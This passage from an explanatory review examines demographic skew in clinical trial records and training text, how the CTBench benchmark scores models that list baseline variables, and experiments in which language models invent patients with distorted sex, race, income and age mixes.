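Trials in different countries also report race and ethnicity differently. *Racial and Ethnic Representation in Dementia Clinical Trials Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes that US trials usually report race and Hispanic origin separately, while British and Canadian trials more often use a single list of ethnic groups. Even an excellent British dementia trial may therefore give a US team the wrong rows for its baseline table.

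Some categories are also too broad for medical use. Zaaijer and Groen point out that racial and ethnic labels are imprecise proxies for genetic ancestry, and that "Asian" covers both East and South Asian people. Age data can be just as coarse. Cheng and colleagues could find the number of participants aged 65 or over in only 150 of 308 adult cancer trials.

In the 2015 registry data, nearly all trials entered their counts of men and women under the heading "Gender". Later rules let investigators report sex as male or female, gender in categories of their own, or both. If a model suggests "gender" because older records used that heading, it is unclear whether staff should ask about sex or gender.

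The older records also contain almost nothing about transgender patients. *Demographic recruitment bias of adults in United States randomized clinical trials* examined 2,977 trials from 2008 to 2019, with about 607,000 participants, and found five transgender participants in three trials. The real number was probably higher, because a trial that offers only "male" and "female" as options cannot count them.

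### Stereotypes in text about disease

Trial reports are a small part of the text that a general-purpose language model learns from. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) looked for stereotypes about disease in the rest of that text, using RedPajama, an open collection of web pages, books, articles and computer code containing about 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). RedPajama's makers built it to imitate the training data of LLaMA-1, a Meta model from 2023.

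The team counted how often demographic terms appeared near disease names. They listed keywords for 18 diseases, six racial or ethnic groups, and men and women, and their program checked the 50 words on either side of each disease name for a demographic term. They then compared each group's share of the matches with its share of the US population, with published figures on who has each disease, and with the patients GPT-4 produced when researchers asked it to write a case of the disease.

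Terms for gender appeared near 43% of the disease mentions, and terms for race near only 8%. Male terms made up 56.4% of the mentions of gender. Black people, who are about 12% of the US population, accounted for 45.7% of the mentions of race. White people accounted for 37.7% and Hispanic people for 7.9%, both well below their population shares.

The text also over-represented Black people, relative to their share of actual patients, for every disease except hepatitis B. It under-represented Hispanic people for nearly all the diseases, most noticeably tuberculosis. It mentioned women too often near HIV/AIDS and too rarely near rheumatoid arthritis.

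The 45.7% is a share of the 8% of disease mentions that come with a racial term, so Black people appear near only about 4% of all disease mentions. Hansen and colleagues suggest that writers often treat White as the default and name a patient's race only when it is something else. They also acknowledge that some matches may refer to the colour black.

A count of racial mentions also can't distinguish a stereotype from a criticism of one. For example, an article complaining that trials enrol too few Black patients would add to the count of mentions of Black patients. The small share of text that names a race may still strongly influence a cohort profile. A request for a trial's racial make-up requires the model to state something that most writing about disease leaves out, and the passages that do state it are the most obvious basis for an answer.

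The demographics of GPT-4's patients only partly matched those in the text. Black people were overrepresented in the text and even more so in the model's output, especially for hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV/AIDS, lupus and sarcoidosis. For hepatitis B, Asian people were mentioned slightly too often in the text but were greatly overrepresented among the model's patients. For tuberculosis, Hispanic people were mentioned too rarely in the text, yet GPT-4 produced too many Hispanic patients. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a few passages, or connect a group to a disease indirectly, through a factor such as poverty.

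GPT-4 and LLaMA-1 are several generations old, so the size of these discrepancies is weak evidence about current models. The tuberculosis result still shows that word counts in a training set don't reliably predict what a model will write.

### Two sources of skew

Trial records and general text can skew a prediction in different directions. The table compares Cheng and colleagues' ratios for cancer trials with the equivalent ratios for text, calculated by dividing Hansen and colleagues' shares by the population shares they used.

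| Group | Share of cancer trial participants ÷ share of new patients | Share of mentions near diseases ÷ share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Black | 0.26 | 3.79 |
| Hispanic | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| White | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Asian | 1.50 | 0.94 |

The columns can be compared only on whether a group is over- or underrepresented, because they cover different diseases and use different benchmarks, and the trial figure for Asian participants includes Pacific Islanders. Both sources underrepresent women and Hispanic people. Black people are underrepresented in past cancer trials but overrepresented in general writing about disease, so a model would put too few Black patients in a cohort profile if it followed the trials and too many if it followed the writing.

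A trial record reporting that 3% of participants were Black can be accurate, but it is a mistake to treat that figure as the share of patients who are Black. Stereotyped writing in training text, by contrast, gives a false picture of the patients themselves, or mentions one group so often that its members seem typical.

The table is limited evidence of where a model's predictions come from. GPT-4 produced too many Black patients, which fits the text better than the trials. However, a request to write up a single case calls for text more like a medical textbook than a trial report, and the same model might rely on different material when the prompt describes a trial. Developers also rarely disclose their training data, so RedPajama is only a stand-in for GPT-4's, and later training can strengthen or weaken an association. For women, the table does not help identify the source, so a prediction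 of 35% women for the hypothetical diabetes trial could come from trial records, training text or an ordinary error.

Finding the cause requires changing only the training text. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*. They trained nine models by combining three model designs with three collections of text, each cut to 89 billion tokens. One collection was mostly medical and scientific literature, and the other two were general-purpose.

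The team then gave each model the opening words of Wikipedia sentences about people of different genders and ethnic groups, and used another program to rate the tone of what the model wrote next. Models trained on the medical collection generally wrote about people of different ethnic groups in a more neutral tone than the Wikipedia originals, and showed no significant shift in tone for men or women. Models trained on one of the general collections tended to write more positively about every ethnic group.

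The choice of training text therefore affected how the models wrote about social groups, at least in tone. But a neutral tone does not guarantee accurate numbers, because a model can describe a cohort with 35% women in neutral language. To separate the two sources of skew, researchers could train otherwise identical models with and without trial reports and ask each for the cohort profile of the same trial.

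## Benchmark tests of models that list baseline variables

CTBench, the benchmark that Neehal and colleagues published with their warning, tests models on the variable list but not on the cohort profile. A model receives the plan of a completed trial and predicts which baseline characteristics the investigators reported. Its score depends on how closely its list matches theirs. The score is a reasonable measure of how well a model reproduces past practice, but it is poor at detecting whether the model neglects a group of patients.

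### The trials and the prompt

Neehal and colleagues searched ClinicalTrials.gov for completed trials with posted results in five common chronic diseases: cancer, diabetes, obesity, hypertension and chronic kidney disease. They kept only trials that reported at least six baseline characteristics. The search returned 1,798 trials, and removing duplicates and incomplete records left 1,693. They used three of these as examples in prompts and the remaining 1,690 for the test. Cancer and diabetes trials make up 57% of the 1,690.

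The team required at least six baseline variables so that each record would include more than age, sex, and race or ethnicity. The benchmark therefore favours well-documented trials, and its records probably cover race and ethnicity better than the registry as a whole.

Like the rest of the registry, these records omit variables that the published articles report. For a trial that compared the diabetes drugs tirzepatide and semaglutide, the registry entry lists age, sex, race, ethnicity, region and glycated haemoglobin. The published article also reports variables such as weight, waist circumference, duration of diabetes, kidney function and other medicines. The team therefore built a second, smaller set from 100 of the 1,690 trials, chosen at random. Annotators copied the variables by hand from the baseline table in each trial's published article.

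For each trial, the model receives the registry's description of the plan, from the title to the main outcomes. The documentation for CTSuggest, an app built on the benchmark at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in New York State, reproduces the prompt. The prompt's instruction is to list "probable baseline features", which means predicting what the trial recorded. But the prompt then defines these features by their purpose, such as describing the participants and assessing the study's validity, and that definition could equally describe what a trial should record.

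### Matching suggestions to the reference list

The benchmark uses three measures, and all of them depend on the number of matches between the model's suggestions and the reference list:

- precision = matches ÷ suggestions
- recall = matches ÷ reference variables
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. It simplifies to twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two lists.

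The same variable can appear under different names, such as "BMI" and "Body Mass Index", so the team used GPT-4o to decide which entries match. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, was also one of the two models under test. It receives both lists and the trial's description, and returns the matched pairs and the unmatched entries from each list. It may use each entry only once. The team also tried a simpler method that converts each name into a string of numbers and pairs the names whose numbers are most alike. In a published example, this method failed to pair "FBG" (fasting blood glucose) with "Fasting plasma glucose", but GPT-4o and three clinical experts paired them.

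The same experts checked GPT-4o's matching on all 100 trials in the smaller set. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. In their 2025 follow-up, Neehal and colleagues report that kappa averaged 0.83 to 0.87 between pairs of experts and 0.78 to 0.85 between GPT-4o and each expert, so GPT-4o matched variables almost as consistently as the experts did. However, the experts checked only lists that GPT-4o had written, so the results cannot be used to tell whether GPT-4o matched its own wording more leniently than Llama 3's.

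The check also covered only the matching, not the quality of the reference lists. The experts could separately mark unmatched suggestions they considered relevant. In the published example, a diabetes trial, all three agreed on the same nine matches but disagreed about which unmatched suggestions were relevant. One marked smoking status, another marked blood pressure and history of cardiovascular disease, and the third marked nothing. The score counts all of these suggestions as errors.

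GPT-4o also made mistakes when matching variables, sometimes including one that was on neither list or using the same one twice. The 2025 follow-up subtracts these matches from the count. This may be why GPT-4o's F1 on the large set, with the same kind of prompt, was 0.52 in the first paper and 0.46 in the second.

The correction does not restore matches that GPT-4o missed. In the follow-up's example, Llama 3 suggested 19 variables for an insulin trial with 11 reference variables, and GPT-4o found seven matches. GPT-4o failed to match "Weight" with "Body Weight", or to match two entries for the use of other diabetes drugs. Seven matches give an F1 of 14/30, or 0.47, and the two missing matches would raise it to 18/30, or 0.60. This is a single trial, and the kappa values suggest that GPT-4o matched most lists more accurately, but the example is a reason to give little weight to F1 differences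 of a few hundredths.

### Scores with and without past trials

The follow-up tested GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with three kinds of prompt. The first contained no examples. The second always contained the same three past trials and their lists of baseline characteristics. The third contained the three trials from the large set that a search program found most similar to the one in question. The table gives the average F1, with precision and recall in brackets.

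| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4o, 1,690 registry records | Llama 3, 1,690 registry records | GPT-4o, 100 articles | Llama 3, 100 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 (0.27, 0.51) | 0.40 (0.32, 0.57) | 0.40 (0.36, 0.50) | 0.46 (0.43, 0.55) |
| Three fixed trials | 0.46 (0.40, 0.58) | 0.45 (0.41, 0.56) | 0.43 (0.39, 0.56) | 0.46 (0.42, 0.57) |
| Three retrieved trials | 0.49 (0.45, 0.63) | 0.51 (0.48, 0.62) | 0.49 (0.53, 0.54) | 0.48 (0.54, 0.50) |

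In the best setting on the large set, the model missed more than a third of the reference variables, and more than half of its suggestions matched none of them. In his doctoral thesis, *Enhancing treatment effect estimation using machine learning and large language models*, Neehal (2025) calls the models' performance on this task "mediocre". GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024 and have been superseded, so the scores are better evidence of how the test works than of what current models can do.

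The scores might overstate how well the two models perform, because all of these trials had posted their results before the test and the models may have seen some of the records in training. The team also ran each prompt only once and reported no margins of error.

Retrieved examples gave the best average F1 for both models on both sets. For GPT-4o on the large set, using the same three example trials for every new trial, whatever its disease, raised F1 by 0.13, and using similar trials instead added only another 0.03. Three arbitrary trials can show a model what a registry record looks like, even if they can't teach it much about kidney disease, and the first paper suggests a similar explanation. Registry records often include "Region of Enrollment" but articles rarely do, and a model is unlikely to guess this without an example.

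Results by disease are less consistent. On the 100 articles, retrieved examples raised GPT-4o's F1 for diabetes trials from 0.45 to 0.56. For hypertension trials, Llama 3's F1 fell from 0.48 with no examples to 0.43 with retrieved ones, but with only 14 such trials, the drop could easily be chance.

### What a model can copy from its examples

Each retrieved example includes a past trial's list of baseline variables. Suppose a team is planning a diabetes trial, and the three most similar past trials all recorded age, sex, race and blood sugar, but none recorded income or menopausal status. The prompt then contains three examples of including the first four variables and omitting the other two. The examples raise the score because the answer key comes from the same kind of source. Investigators in one field tend to measure similar things, and a company that runs several trials of one drug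 will often reuse its own baseline table. A model that copies the field's habits, including its omissions, will therefore match the next trial's list better.

The scores provide indirect evidence that retrieved examples made the models' lists shorter. Recall divided by precision roughly estimates how many variables a model suggested for each one on the reference list. With retrieved examples, this ratio fell from about 1.9 to 1.4 for GPT-4o on the large set, and from about 1.3 to 0.9 for Llama 3 on the 100 articles. The shorter lists left out many suggestions that matched nothing, but Llama 3 also lost some that would have matched, since its recall on the articles fell from 0.55 to 0.50. One possible reason is that the retrieved examples came from registry records, which are usually shorter than the tables in articles.

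It is unclear which variables disappeared. They may have been obscure, unnecessary laboratory tests. Researchers could test whether social characteristics disappear first by running the same prompt twice, once with examples that record education and once with that row deleted, and counting how often the model suggests education. Neither paper includes such an experiment.

CTSuggest makes this kind of imitation the default. Users load a past trial or describe a new one, and a language model proposes baseline variables. The app uses GPT-4o with three example trials unless the user changes the settings, according to documentation from March 2025. The prompt includes the instruction "Follow the same pattern for your responses." According to an earlier version of the documentation, the examples help the output align more closely with the reference lists.

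The first of the three default examples is ACCORD, whose list in CTBench omits education. A user who keeps the default settings therefore gives the model an example without education, whatever disease the new trial is about. The prompt also names seven typical variables, including age, sex, blood pressure and smoking status, but not race or any measure of income or education. Users can replace the example trials, which would help if they knew which trials had good lists.

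The app can score its suggestions only for past trials, because a new trial has no reference list to compare them with. By default, the app explains why each suggested variable is relevant. This may help a reviewer reject a poor suggestion, but the app doesn't explain why the model left other variables out.

### Why the score cannot detect bias

ACCORD has 11 reference variables in CTBench. The table shows how four possible lists would score if the matching were perfect.

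| Suggested list for ACCORD | Suggestions | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 reference variables | 11 | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same without race and ethnicity | 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| The same without cholesterol and triglycerides | 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| All 11 plus education, income and insurance status | 14 | 11 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

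For the list without race and ethnicity, F1 is 2 × 9 ÷ (9 + 11) = 0.90. For the list with three extra social variables, it is 2 × 11 ÷ (14 + 11) = 0.88. A developer choosing between two models by F1 would prefer the one that omits race and ethnicity to the one that includes every variable in the reference list and adds social variables. Omitting race and ethnicity also lowers the score by the same amount as omitting cholesterol and triglycerides.

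Recall alone would rank the last list above the two incomplete ones. The first paper called recall the more interesting measure because a missing variable can undermine a trial's conclusions, whereas the follow-up prioritized F1. But a model could get excellent recall by suggesting 200 variables for every trial. Recall also depends only on how many reference variables are missing, not on which ones.

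The preference for common variables applies to any list. Suppose that the model's list and the reference list have *n* entries in total and *m* matches, so that F1 = 2*m*/*n*. Adding a suggestion that has probability *p* of being on the reference list changes the expected F1 to 2(*m* + *p*)/(*n* + 1). This is an improvement only if *p* is greater than *m*/*n*, which is half of the current F1.

The best settings achieved an F1 of about 0.50. At that level, suggesting a variable raises the expected score if more than 25% of similar trials recorded it. Race is usually above this threshold. Education is far below it, since only two of the 441 cancer trials in Unger's review reported it. Suggesting education for a similar cancer trial would therefore lower the expected score, however useful the information might be.

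The threshold rises as models improve, and would be 40% at an F1 of 0.80. CTBench doesn't include trials of atrial fibrillation, 32% of which reported race. If a benchmark scored those trials in the same way, suggesting race would raise a mediocre model's score and lower an excellent one's. GPT-4o and Llama 3 were not trained to maximise this score, so the calculation doesn't explain their answers, but it does show which behaviour the score would favour if a developer used it to choose prompts or train a model.

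F1 also does not depend on how a trial defines its variables. In the published examples, GPT-4o paired "Gender" with "Sex" and "Racial Group" with "Race", which is sensible for checking whether two lists include the same variables. But a list of names does not specify categories, and a model would get full credit for "Race" whether it was using the categories of 1997 or those of 2024.

The suggested lists are more informative than the scores. The two papers print three lists, two by GPT-4o and one by Llama 3, all for diabetes trials. All three include age, sex and race, but none includes ethnicity, education or income. Three lists for one disease are not enough to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the models did not generally avoid race and were more likely to leave out social circumstances. The team could check this across all 1,690 trials by counting how often the models suggested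 each demographic variable when the trial had recorded it. If the team kept the models' answers, it would not need to run them again.

In Neehal's thesis, the chapter on variable lists evaluates the models by comparing their suggestions with past trials. Separate chapters address demographic representativeness, covering how to choose and weight patients so that a study population resembles the target population.

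### Later benchmarks of trial design

Two larger or newer benchmarks also test language models on trial design, but neither has a task on listing baseline variables. *TRIALPANORAMA* (2025) combines about 1.66 million trial records from 15 sources. Five of its eight tasks concern design: choosing the treatment groups, the eligibility criteria and the main outcomes, estimating the number of participants, and predicting whether the trial will finish. Its results records include some baseline characteristics, but no task requires a model to predict them.

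The eligibility task is the most relevant to who takes part in a trial. A model reads a trial's title and summary and chooses the trial's real criteria from four options. The wrong options are plausible because they come mostly from other trials cited in the same systematic review. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini chose correctly 76% and 80% of the time. An answer is scored as correct only if it matches the trial's actual criteria, so if the investigators excluded everyone over 70 without a good reason, a model has to choose the list with that exclusion.

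Models can also be trained on past practice. *Benchmarking and developing large language models using one million clinical trials* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version of this work, describes two small open models trained on records from the same database. One of them, with 8 billion parameters, chose the right eligibility criteria 87% of the time, compared with 84% for o3-mini in the new tests. The team kept the most recent trials for testing, so the models could not have memorised the answers from the training records and had instead learned how investigators tend to write criteria. Wang and colleagues caution that answers taken from past trials reflect historical practice and are not necessarily the best design choices. The paper does not report whether training also made the models more likely to choose restrictive criteria.

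In *TrialDesignBench*, a model has to recommend a statistical method for choosing the dose in each of 617 early dose-finding cancer trials. The benchmark does not use past designs as its answer key. *TrialDesignBench* argues that a recent FDA initiative changed what counts as a good design, so most recorded trials no longer show the right answer. Its answers come from a decision tree based on the steps that experienced statisticians follow, and experts reviewed the results. The experts moved 31 of the 51 trials that had initially received a design for testing drugs in combination to designs for a single drug.

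A benchmark of baseline variables could work in the same way. Experts could list what a trial should record under current standards, and a model would earn credit for suggesting education if the experts considered it important. The list would have gaps, since experts also disagree and change their minds. But they would at least have to decide whether to include each variable, whereas a past trial may have omitted one because nobody thought of it.

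*TrialDesignBench* also tested much newer models than CTBench did, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5. Given only basic information from the registry, the five models had an average balanced accuracy of 0.23. (Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers for each type of design, averaged over the types.) The models' average rose to 0.31 when the prompt included details from the trial's protocol, and to 0.53 when it also included facts that experts had inferred, such as how quickly patients were likely to enrol. Adding the decision tree raised the average to 0.73.

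Choosing a dose-finding method is a very different task from listing variables, so these figures do not predict how the same models would do on CTBench. They do suggest that registry descriptions leave out much of what designers know. CTBench gives models only such descriptions, so the models may have missed some variables because they lacked information about the trial rather than medical knowledge.

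### The nearest test of a newer model

The HIV study by Li and Wei is the best available comparison of older and newer models on choosing variables. GPT-5.4 found 88% of the experts' variables, with an F1 of 0.69. A smaller version of GPT-5.4 did about as well, finding 91% with an F1 of 0.68. Llama 3, in a version that can run offline, found 13%, with an F1 of 0.19.

The gap suggests that CTBench's scores for Llama 3 are a poor guide to how a newer model would perform. But the gap probably exaggerates the progress, because Llama 3 suggested very few variables in the HIV study, while the larger version tested in CTBench usually suggested too many.

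Even with the higher recall, GPT-5.4 could have missed race, one of the experts' ten variables, in every run. A recall of 88% means that it missed about 1.2 of the ten variables per run. Li and Wei counted two clinical variables separately, and the model missed each in 8% of its 100 runs, or about 0.16 misses per run in total. That leaves about one miss per run among the other eight variables, which include race. If these misses were spread evenly, the model listed race in about 87% of runs. The same averages would also result if it never listed race and almost always listed the other seven.

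## Experiments in which models invent patients

The closest evidence on skewed cohort profiles comes from experiments in which models describe imaginary patients and researchers count how many are women, Black, and so on. None of these experiments starts from a trial plan. The skew they measure could enter a cohort profile, but the experiments alone don't show that it would.

### How the experiments work

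Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, introduced the method that most later studies follow. They asked GPT-4 for a short description of a patient with a named disease, including demographic details. For each of 18 diseases, they ran ten versions of the request 100 times each, which gave 1,000 patients per disease. They compared the patients' sex and race with published US figures on who has each disease.

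For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 966 of the 1,000 patients GPT-4 invented were Black, and 810 were Black women. For rheumatoid arthritis, 97% of the patients whose sex GPT-4 specified were women. Black people have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, and women of rheumatoid arthritis, but their real shares of patients are much lower. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites US estimates that about 38% of sarcoidosis patients are Black and 66% of people with rheumatoid arthritis are women.

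GPT-4 also produced too many men for diseases that affect the sexes about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer. It produced too few Hispanic and Asian patients for most diseases.

When Zack and colleagues named the United States in the prompt, the results hardly changed. When they named Canada, GPT-4 produced many more White patients for most diseases, although Canada's population is more racially diverse than the US population. Adding a trial's location to the prompt would therefore not necessarily give a planner a better profile.

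The size of the differences in these experiments is more informative than their statistical significance. Nearly all of them are significant, but with 1,000 patients per disease, even a modest gap will be. Zack and colleagues chose that number to detect a gap of 7 percentage points.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them produce patients who resemble the people who actually have a disease. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They used the same method with 18 conditions, but told the models that the patients came from the US population. The two models produced 36,000 patients in total.

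Misrepresentation is a group's share of the invented patients minus its share of real patients, in percentage points. If 60% of a model's HIV patients are Black and the true figure is 40%, the misrepresentation is +20. The table gives the median misrepresentation over the 18 conditions, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
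| White | −8 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +1) | −9 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −5 (−37 to 0) | −4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

These errors are large. With a misrepresentation of +44 percentage points, a model would generate a profile with 64% Black participants for a disease in which 20% of patients are Black. With −27 points for women, the profile for a disease that affects both sexes equally would have 23% women, which is further off than the 35% in the hypothetical diabetes trial.

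The reasoning models did no better than GPT-4 overall and may have done worse. Docking and colleagues counted a gap of more than 20 points as significant misrepresentation. o3-mini misrepresented at least one racial group by that much in 14 of the 18 conditions and DeepSeek-R1 in 16, compared with 12 for GPT-4. For sex, the counts were 10 for o3-mini and 12 for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4. GPT-4's median gap for Black patients was +15 points. The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study rather than a new run with the same prompts, so small differences between the models are weak evidence that one performs better than another.

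The ranges also show that a newer model can lose one stereotype and keep another. GPT-4 had produced too many Asian patients with hepatitis B. The newer o3-mini did not over-represent Asian patients in any condition (its highest value is 0), while DeepSeek-R1 over-represented them by 47 points in at least one.

Docking and colleagues also read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before 20 of its cases. When choosing a patient's demographics, the model cited links between diseases and groups, using phrases like "more prevalent in" but no figures. The sample is small, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Still, the phrase suggests the model may have confused a group's risk with its share of patients.

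Sarcoidosis is more prevalent in Black people, but most US patients with the disease are not Black. Black people are about 12% of the US population and 38% of its sarcoidosis patients, which makes them roughly four times as likely as other Americans to have the disease. A model that assumes a patient is Black because of this higher prevalence will still be wrong for about 62% of patients. A cohort profile should instead be based on each group's share of patients.

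The medians also depend on which conditions were included. Zack and colleagues deliberately included diseases with strong links, real or perceived, to particular groups, so a random sample of the diseases studied in trials might well give smaller medians.

### Heart disease

For heart disease, the skew is in patients' sex. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o each write 15,000 cases covering 15 cardiovascular conditions. Men made up 90% of GPT-4's heart failure patients, compared with about 50% of real patients in the US, and 88% of its high blood pressure patients, compared with about 49% in reality. A team that enrolled to match the heart failure profile would get the mix in the earlier worked example, where the trial overstated the average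 benefit by 2.4 points.

GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o over-represented men in 11, by an average of 19 points, and women in the other four, by an average of 17. This is an improvement, but 93% of GPT-4o's heart attack patients were still men, compared with about 61% of real patients.

GPT-4o generated too many women for four of the 15 conditions and too many men for the rest. Averaging these errors partly cancels them, leaving about 9 points too many men. The average error is about 18 points if direction is ignored. A trial studies one condition, so the second figure is the better guide to how wrong the predicted patient profile for that trial might be.

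Krieger and colleagues chose major cardiovascular diseases and diseases with known or supposed sex differences to make any bias easier to find, but the result for high blood pressure does not depend on that choice alone. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, had seven open models write 140,000 invented health records for 20 diseases. In the records from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 95.7% of patients with high blood pressure were men. Huang and colleagues put the real figure at 52.2%, about three points above the one Krieger and colleagues used, but that difference is small next to the model's error of more than 40 points.

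Huang and colleagues also found that larger models wrote more complete records but with stronger demographic skews. For diseases that mostly affect women, larger models tended to produce even more women, while for diseases that affect both sexes about equally, they tended to produce more men. The study tested only seven models from three families, so it is unclear how widely this pattern holds.

### Income, education and age

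Most of these studies count only sex and race. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, also counted income, education and health insurance. They asked three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, for cases of high blood pressure, diabetes and hepatitis B in China, and compared 8,289 usable answers with national surveys. The diabetes figures are the most striking:

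| Share of diabetes patients | National survey | Qwen | Ernie | Baichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority | 7.5% | 20.2% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Low education | 45.5% | 14.9% | 84.1% | 27.0% |
| Low income | 43.2% | 13.2% | 61.1% | 23.1% |

All three models are badly wrong about education, but their plain average is 42%, close to the survey. The average for ethnic minorities is 7.4%, almost exactly right. Liu and colleagues therefore found no significant bias for diabetes on either characteristic when they pooled the models. A trial team that relied on a single model would not have its errors cancelled out by the others. With Ernie, the team would plan for mostly poor and little-educated patients, and with Qwen, for mostly better-off and better-educated ones.

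According to the paper's summary, the three models consistently over-represented people with high education and high income. The separate results show this does not hold for Ernie's patients with diabetes or high blood pressure.

Age has received less attention. Veenhuizen and O’Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, asked two OpenAI models for 250 UK patients each, without naming a disease, and compared them with the 2021 census of England and Wales. One was GPT-3.5. The paper calls the other "GPT-4-mini-2024-07-18", which is probably GPT-4o mini, released by OpenAI on that date. Neither model produced anyone under 25. The oldest patient was 47 for GPT-3.5 and 56 for the newer model. Men made up 65% of the GPT-3.5 patients and 93% of the newer model's.

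The census is a poor standard here because people who see a doctor are older than the general population. Real patients would include even more people over 56, which makes the invented patients' ages look even less realistic. ACCORD's participants were 62 on average, so a profile drawn from either group would miss most of them.

The results for sex and ethnicity are weaker evidence. Veenhuizen and O'Malley inferred both from the patients' names, and the newer model used only nine different full names in 250 answers. It called 186 of the patients John and gave 211 the surname Smith. "John Smith" is a conventional placeholder, so the 93% may reflect the use of stock names more than what the model learned about who falls ill. Based on GPT-3.5's names, an estimated 74.4% of its patients were White British, the same as in the census, and none were Asian or Black. But many Black British people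 have English names, and the tool that inferred ethnicity from names would tend to count them as White.

### Opposite skews from the same model

A model can over-represent a group in one disease and under-represent it in another. DeepSeek-R1 under-represented Hispanic patients by up to 26 percentage points in some conditions and over-represented them by up to 53 in others. GPT-4 made almost all of its rheumatoid arthritis patients women and almost all of its heart failure patients men. Testing a model on one disease is therefore little help in predicting its skew in a trial for another.

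The request also affects which race models assign. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models the answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to describe the person who might have written them. The request did not mention illness. GPT-4o made 99% of these people White and almost none Black, whereas two other OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3-mini, produced too many Black people when the request named a disease. This fits the suggestion by Hansen and colleagues that writers treat White as the default.

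In this experiment, 91% of the people GPT-3.5 invented were women, although 65% of the UK patients invented by the same version had been men. The questionnaires partly explain the difference, because an earlier study had simulated them for a group of students who were 79% female. GPT-4o received the same questionnaires, but only 26% of the people it invented were women.

o3-mini's answers include too many Black patients in most of the 18 conditions, whereas the cancer trials that Cheng and colleagues examined had too few. A planner who followed o3-mini would therefore aim for too many Black participants. If recruitment then fell short, as it often does, the trial might by luck end up closer to the right share. GPT-4 leaves out women with heart disease in 14 of 15 conditions, so its error would not offset a shortfall in recruiting them.

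### Where a model stores a patient's sex

Ahsan and colleagues looked for the source of these skews inside OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small model whose internal workings are open to inspection. It had much the same skews as GPT-4. Women made up 98% of its sarcoidosis patients and 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients, compared with about 64% and 76% in reality. Asian people made up 74% of its hepatitis B patients, compared with about 21% in reality.

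A language model passes each word, or piece of a word, through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a new set of numbers. Ahsan and colleagues used a technique called activation patching, which copies some of these numbers from one prompt into another:

1. They ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the numbers that one layer produced for the word "Male".
2. They ran it on a request for a patient with multiple sclerosis, and replaced the numbers for one piece of that prompt with the saved ones.
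3. They checked whether the model became more likely to write "Male" as the patient's gender.

To compare locations, they calculated a score for each layer and each piece of the prompt:

score = (probability of "Male" after the change − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

If the probability of a male patient was 6% before the change and 53% after, the score is 0.47 ÷ 0.94 = 0.5. A score of 1 means that the change raised the probability to 100%.

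The highest scores came from a layer in the middle of the model, at the last piece of the disease's name. Copying the numbers unchanged had little effect, but doubling them made every invented patient a man. In one printed example, Sarah Johnson, a 42-year-old with multiple sclerosis, became John Smith, aged 45, with almost the same medical history.

Saved numbers from the name of a disease could also change a patient's sex, without any explicit statement of sex. Numbers from the word "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer turned patients into men. Numbers from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8% to 96%. In this model, the numbers for a disease's name therefore encode a sex before the model writes anything about the patient.

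Race was harder to change. Both early and middle layers affected it, and changing a single layer switched the race of only some patients. Changing several neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests that the model stores race in a more scattered way.

The stored sex and race also affected the model's answers about depression risk. Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety, removed words that revealed the patient's sex, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often when they inserted the numbers for "Female" than those for "Male". The gap between "Black" and "White" was about 8 points. An assumed sex or race might similarly affect other rows in a cohort profile, such as the expected share of participants with depression, but the study did not test this.

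Activation patching could make every invented patient with multiple sclerosis male, whereas a correct profile would have about 24% men. The experiment located the link between disease and sex in one small model but did not show how to adjust the link to the right strength.

### A typical case or an estimate?

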